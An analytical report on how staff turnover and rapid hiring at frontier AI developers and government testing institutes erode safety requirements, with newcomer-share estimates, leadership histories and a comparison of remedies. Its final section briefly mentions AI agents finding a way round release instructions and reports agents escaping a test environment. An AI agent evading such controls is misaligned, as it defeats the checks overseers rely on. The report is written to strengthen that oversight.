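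Ton and Huckman's results support strict procedures for the repetitive parts of safety work, such as recording when someone first noticed an incident or confirming that the evaluators tested the version about to go on sale. They don't show that strict procedures also protect judgement when staff leave. Strict procedures can also preserve a means–ends gap, because each new evaluator will run a useless test exactly as their predecessor did. A newcomer should follow the procedure during a release but have some way to challenge it afterwards.

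March's argument for turnover relies on a simulation that checks everyone's beliefs against the true facts, so the code copies only people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Managers at a developer have no list of true facts to check against. If a newcomer thinks a test misses dangerous abilities and a veteran thinks it is fine, managers may go by seniority and lose the newcomer's insight. If they instead favour new ideas for being new, they will adopt the newcomer's mistakes as well.

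A developer can create some of the missing feedback itself. It could give both people an old model whose dangerous abilities it already knows, without telling them what those are, and see whose test finds more of them. This works only for known dangers, so it can't settle every disagreement.

Financial auditing is a closer comparison than retail, because auditors also check other people's work and may not learn for years that they missed something. *A Survival Analysis of Organizational Turnover in the Auditing Profession* puts peak turnover in audit firms at 15–20% and cites three recent studies that link staff turnover to poorer audits. It also notes that firms gain from turnover when mostly poor performers leave. But accounting rules change slowly, so auditors have less need than AI evaluators for newcomers who question old methods.

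The case for some turnover is strongest where AI models change quickly, because an evaluator's beliefs about what they can do may be out of date within a year. But March's simulated organisation always has 50 people, with each newcomer replacing someone who has left, whereas frontier developers also grow. If a company doubles its staff in a year, newcomers make up half its staff even if nobody leaves, and there may be too few longer-serving staff to explain the reasons behind its rules to everyone who joins.

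## Turnover in AI organisations and how to plan for it

Hiring and departures both increase the share of a frontier developer's staff who weren't there when a safety requirement began. The available figures suggest that hiring has the larger effect, although these developers have a reputation for losing senior people to one another.

### Growth and departures

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical careers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki followed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. Since 2022, the number of these staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for each one who left, Anthropic hired 22 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's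 ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

This ratio falls when a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't rise, so on its own it doesn't show how fast a company loses staff. Zeki also leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff. Lawyers and managers are responsible for many of a developer's legal duties, so the data may miss the departures that most affect those duties. And because Zeki relies on public information, it may undercount the staff it does track.

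An older comparison by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many employees hired over the previous two years had stayed (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. On these figures, OpenAI kept recent hires about as well as Meta, a large, established technology company, and Anthropic kept considerably more.

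Retention figures of this kind can make a fast-growing company seem better at keeping staff than it is, because its recent hires have had less time to leave. A company that steadily loses 20% of its staff a year will have kept 64% of the people it hired two years ago, but 89% of those it hired six months ago. SignalFire's figures also predate the departures of 2026.

### How many of the staff are new?

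The newcomer share is the fraction of current staff who joined within the past year. Zeki's growth rates and ratios are enough to estimate it roughly.

Suppose a company starts the year with N staff and grows by a fraction g, and r people join for each one who leaves. If D people leave, rD join, and the difference must equal the growth:

rD − D = gN, so D = gN / (r − 1)

The number of arrivals is r times this, and the company ends the year with N(1 + g) staff. If nobody joins and leaves within the same year, the newcomer share is therefore

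rg / ((r − 1)(1 + g))

For every 100 staff OpenAI had at the start of the year, about 21 would leave and 118 would join. Of the 197 at the end of the year, about 60% would be new.

| | Growth a year | Arrivals per departure | Departures, as a share of opening staff | Newcomer share | Newcomer share if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 60% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 63% | 60% |
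| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 | 27% | 43% | 21% |

These results are only illustrative, because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 or, at Google DeepMind, a single quarter of 2026. The mismatch matters most for Google DeepMind, where using the 2023 ratio of 12 in the same formula gives departures of about 2% and a newcomer share of 23%. The formula also overstates the newcomer share if some people join and leave within the year.

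The last column shows how much of the effect comes from growth. If nobody had left, OpenAI's newcomer share would still be 49%, and Anthropic's would hardly change. Anthropic loses a much smaller fraction of its staff than OpenAI but has about as many newcomers, so a manager who looks only at resignations could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has little to worry about.

AI developers don't appear to lose staff unusually fast. Implied departures over the year are about 14% of average headcount at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic, while peak turnover in audit firms is 15–20%. The comparison is loose, since auditors and AI researchers have different careers.

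Turnover may be much higher among senior people. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026. Company-wide figures also omit people who change jobs without leaving. Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left since it appeared. The Financial Times reported that the company had also moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year. A safety requirement can lose its owner through an internal move as well as a departure.

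### How quickly training wears thin

Suppose a developer trains all 100 of its staff to report suspicious behaviour by a model, and never repeats the course. Each year 30% of the existing staff leave, and the total number of staff doubles.

| | Trained staff | All staff | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| After one year | 70 | 200 | 35% |
| After two years | 49 | 400 | 12% |

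After two years, departures alone would have reduced the trained share of staff to 49%, and growth alone would have reduced it to 25%. A company that announces that all its staff are trained could truthfully repeat the claim a year later if it counted only the people who were there for the course.

To keep everyone trained, the company would have to train 130 newcomers in the first year and 260 in the second. At the end of the first year, there would be almost two newcomers for each person who remembered why the requirement began. New staff would therefore learn much of the job from other new staff, who can pass on a misunderstanding as easily as the rule.

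### Who has led OpenAI's Preparedness work

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, and the leadership of that work has changed several times. The table draws on TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*, Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025), The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

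| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI creates the team, with Aleksander Madry as its head |
| Less than a year later | OpenAI moves Madry to a job on AI reasoning |
| December 2025 | OpenAI advertises for a new head of Preparedness |
| Early 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro takes the post, having worked on safety at Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, announces his departure; Saachi Jain becomes interim head, reporting to Mia Glaese |
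| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July; OpenAI denies it |

The disagreement is partly about wording. A spokesperson told Constantin that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects separately. The spokesperson's published statement doesn't mention Scandinaro. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported in July that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness.

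Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained July's wider reorganisation to staff by writing that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". He told Wired that safety work should shape launch decisions earlier. That is sensible, because safety staff who are brought in late can do little except object. But Glaese now leads both research and safety. If safety work delays research, Glaese has to choose between them, and anyone more senior may never hear about it.

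Constantin's main concern is that no single team now has a complete view. This could matter in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI's defence depended on the combination of high cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A cybersecurity expert could judge the first and an expert on AI self-improvement might judge the second, so someone has to be responsible for assessing them together. Jain is the obvious candidate, since all three leaders report to her. To check that someone has this responsibility, an outside evaluator could ask who signed the last combined assessment and who will sign the next.

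OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026. The seven-person team, created in 2024, worked to ensure that highly advanced AI would benefit humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up" and took the title of chief futurist. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that he had left OpenAI by August. Biological and cyber risk still have named leaders, but published accounts name nobody who took over the mission alignment team's work. A company can reasonably end a research project, but if the team also had continuing duties, such as reviewing certain decisions, OpenAI would need to list them and give each one a new owner.

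A change of leadership can also weaken promises that a leader made personally. In August Demis Hassabis, who had said he would support a joint pause, handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman. Unless the company wrote that support into its policy, his successor is free to take another view.

### Changes at the US and UK testing institutes

Public bodies lose leaders too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models for their governments. The UK institute has no regulatory power, but governments may well turn to such bodies for the technical judgement they need for supervision.

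CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July, when Arvind Raman, head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the outset. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* adds that the Commerce Department gave no date for naming a permanent director.

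The British institute changed leaders almost as often but could still draw on more of what they knew. Oliver Ilott was still director in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, then replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. In August 2026, Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director. De Zoete had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

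Ilott now leads the government's AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September but stayed as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has worked there since before it became an institute (government biography, *Nate Burnikell*). De Zoete can therefore ask several of his predecessors' colleagues why the institute does something a certain way, but Raman might find this harder at CAISI.

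These facts don't show that either institute's tests got better or worse. Experienced evaluators can stay through several changes of director, and nobody has published comparable staff turnover figures for the two institutes.

The British institute also has many newcomers because it is growing. It grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. If its staff tripled, growth averaged about 73% a year, and at that rate roughly 42% of staff would have joined within the past year even if nobody had left. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If much of that goes on hiring, the institute will have to train another large group.

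Departures are the larger problem at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency has lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, during Donald Trump's second term. If the workload hasn't changed, each remaining employee has 50% more to do. Training newcomers won't solve that, so managers have to choose which duties to drop before tired staff start dropping them on their own.

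### Moving between government and developers

Governments recruit from developers because few other people know how to test a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute says its leaders include former heads of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Policy experts also move to developers. The Carnegie guide to carrying out SB 53, by Singer and colleagues, lists 18 authors and advisers, including one who now works at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

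An official who used to run a developer's tests knows where a company might cut corners. She may also have friends there, own shares in it, or hope to go back. Removing anyone with such a past, as the White House did with Burns, avoids the conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who could do the job. A narrower rule would bar an official from decisions about her former employer for two years and require her to sell her shares in it. A small office would need a second expert to handle those decisions.

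Higher pay at AI developers makes departures from the British institute likely. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. OpenAI advertised its Preparedness post at $550,000. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and managers can plan for that. If an evaluator intends to stay for two years, her successor could start in month 21 and work beside her for three months.

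### Should regulators rotate inspectors?

Some turnover among supervisors can be deliberate. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah (2017) compared American inspections of medical-device factories with their later product recalls. They found a higher risk of recalls when the same investigator kept returning to a factory, and recommended rotating investigators between sites. A plausible reason is that people stop looking closely at a place they think they know.

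The evidence comes from routine inspections, and managers may have sent an investigator back to a factory because it was already in trouble. Factories also change more slowly than AI developers. An inspector who returns to a developer after a year will find new models and many new staff, which may keep her alert but also gives her more to relearn.

Repeated contact has benefits too. The laboratory safety staff in Huising and Silbey's study could find workable fixes because they knew the people and came back to see what had happened. An agency can keep some of that knowledge by rotating its inspectors in stages. If it had six evaluators at one developer, it could replace two each year, so that each served three years and four people who knew the company remained after every change. Cal OES has two proposed positions for SB 53, so its nearest equivalent would be for the two people to swap developers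 and both read the most serious reports.

### Which remedies are worth their cost?

Nobody seems to have directly tested which remedies help keep a safety requirement in place despite turnover at an AI developer. The ratings below are based on studies of other kinds of work and on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deputy for each owner | Part of one person's time | Mostly reasoning and individual cases | The owner and deputy may leave together |
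| A written reason for each rule | A few minutes for each decision | Reasoning only | The reason becomes outdated |
| Training before access | Delays every newcomer's first work | Better training went with wider use of new software in factories; in Ontario's hospitals, education did not produce a clear fall in deaths | People can pass a course without learning to do the task |
| A handover test | Perhaps two days for each new owner | A rehearsing team did well in a small study of heart surgery | Covers only situations that someone thought to include |
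| An automatic gate | Engineering and upkeep | Indirect: shops that enforced procedures coped better with turnover | Keeps a useless test in place |

The newcomer calculation helps to rank these measures. In the OpenAI example, 118 people join for every 100 employed at the start of the year, but only 21 of them replace someone. Deputies and handover tests don't help the other 97, who have no predecessor, while training before access reaches all 118. A growing company should put most of its effort into that training and keep handover tests for the few posts that carry a legal duty or the power to stop a release.

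Training has to include practice at the work itself. A developer could require each newcomer to review a past release and explain her decision to someone experienced before she is allowed to approve releases. If this takes a day per person, training 130 newcomers takes 130 working days, plus the assessors' time.

Writing down the reason for a rule is the easiest remedy and probably the best place to start. For the launch manager's five-point rule on repeating an evaluation, one line could be enough, such as "Five points, because repeated runs varied by up to four; reconsider if the test changes." The successor can then raise the limit if the test has become noisier, or leave it alone if she only finds it inconvenient. Lawyers may worry about how candid notes would look in a lawsuit, but the company can keep the notes factual, and without them it may struggle to show that a later change was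 reasonable.

Departures often come in groups, which makes deputies less reliable as backups. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* observes that one major departure can spur others. Suppose an owner and her deputy each have a 15% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that both leave is about 2%. If the deputy follows the owner half the time, it rises to 7.5%. The company can reduce this risk by choosing a deputy from another team, who is less likely to follow the owner.

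In a handover test, the new owner of a rule decides old cases without seeing the original decisions. One case might involve a model whose score rose by six points after the early evaluation. If she would release it without a new evaluation, she may have misunderstood the rule, or she may have noticed that it no longer makes sense. Her predecessor should discuss her answers with her before leaving. Google DeepMind reportedly pays some departing researchers for six to 12 months while barring them from joining rivals. A company with such an arrangement could ask departing staff to stay available for their successors' questions.

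Hiring from competitors can replace some lost knowledge. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Someone who ran tests at one of these companies needs less training at another, and can explain how their old employer handled similar problems. But developers that exchange staff may develop shared blind spots, so a safety team still benefits from people who have worked in other fields, such as virology or nuclear inspection.

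### Rules inside the tools of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work at frontier developers, such as writing code and running tests. A developer can put a safety requirement into these agents' instructions or permissions. The requirement then applies to every agent at once and stays in place when staff leave.

Permissions are more dependable than instructions. An agent told to wait for a test result before releasing a model may misread the instruction or find a way round it, but an agent without the credentials to release the model has to wait until a person or another system provides them. Permissions can still fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw, as OpenAI learned when its agents escaped from a test environment.

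Agents also turn over, all on the same day, when a developer replaces the model that runs them. The new model may interpret an old instruction differently, for instance by treating a nearly finished version as close enough to the final one. A company that replaces its model every six weeks faces this risk almost nine times a year. It should therefore give each new model the same handover test as a human owner: a set of old cases, including some where the right action is to stop and ask.

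The harder problem is noticing when the rule itself is wrong. A person who runs the same weapons test for the third time may wonder why the model gets only one attempt at each question. An AI agent may also ask this if encouraged to, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. In March's simulation, an organisation stopped correcting its errors once everyone shared its beliefs, and identical agents start out close to that point. The staff who used to run the test also move on, and newcomers may never learn that the rule exists.

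Each rule in an agent's tools needs a human owner, a written reason and a review date. Once a quarter, someone could run the test by hand and compare the result with the agents'. The owner could also submit an old model that should fail and check whether the release gate blocks it. If the gate breaks unnoticed, a quarterly check will find the fault after six weeks on average. By then, at eight releases a year, about one model will have gone through the broken gate, and the evaluators will have to retest it.
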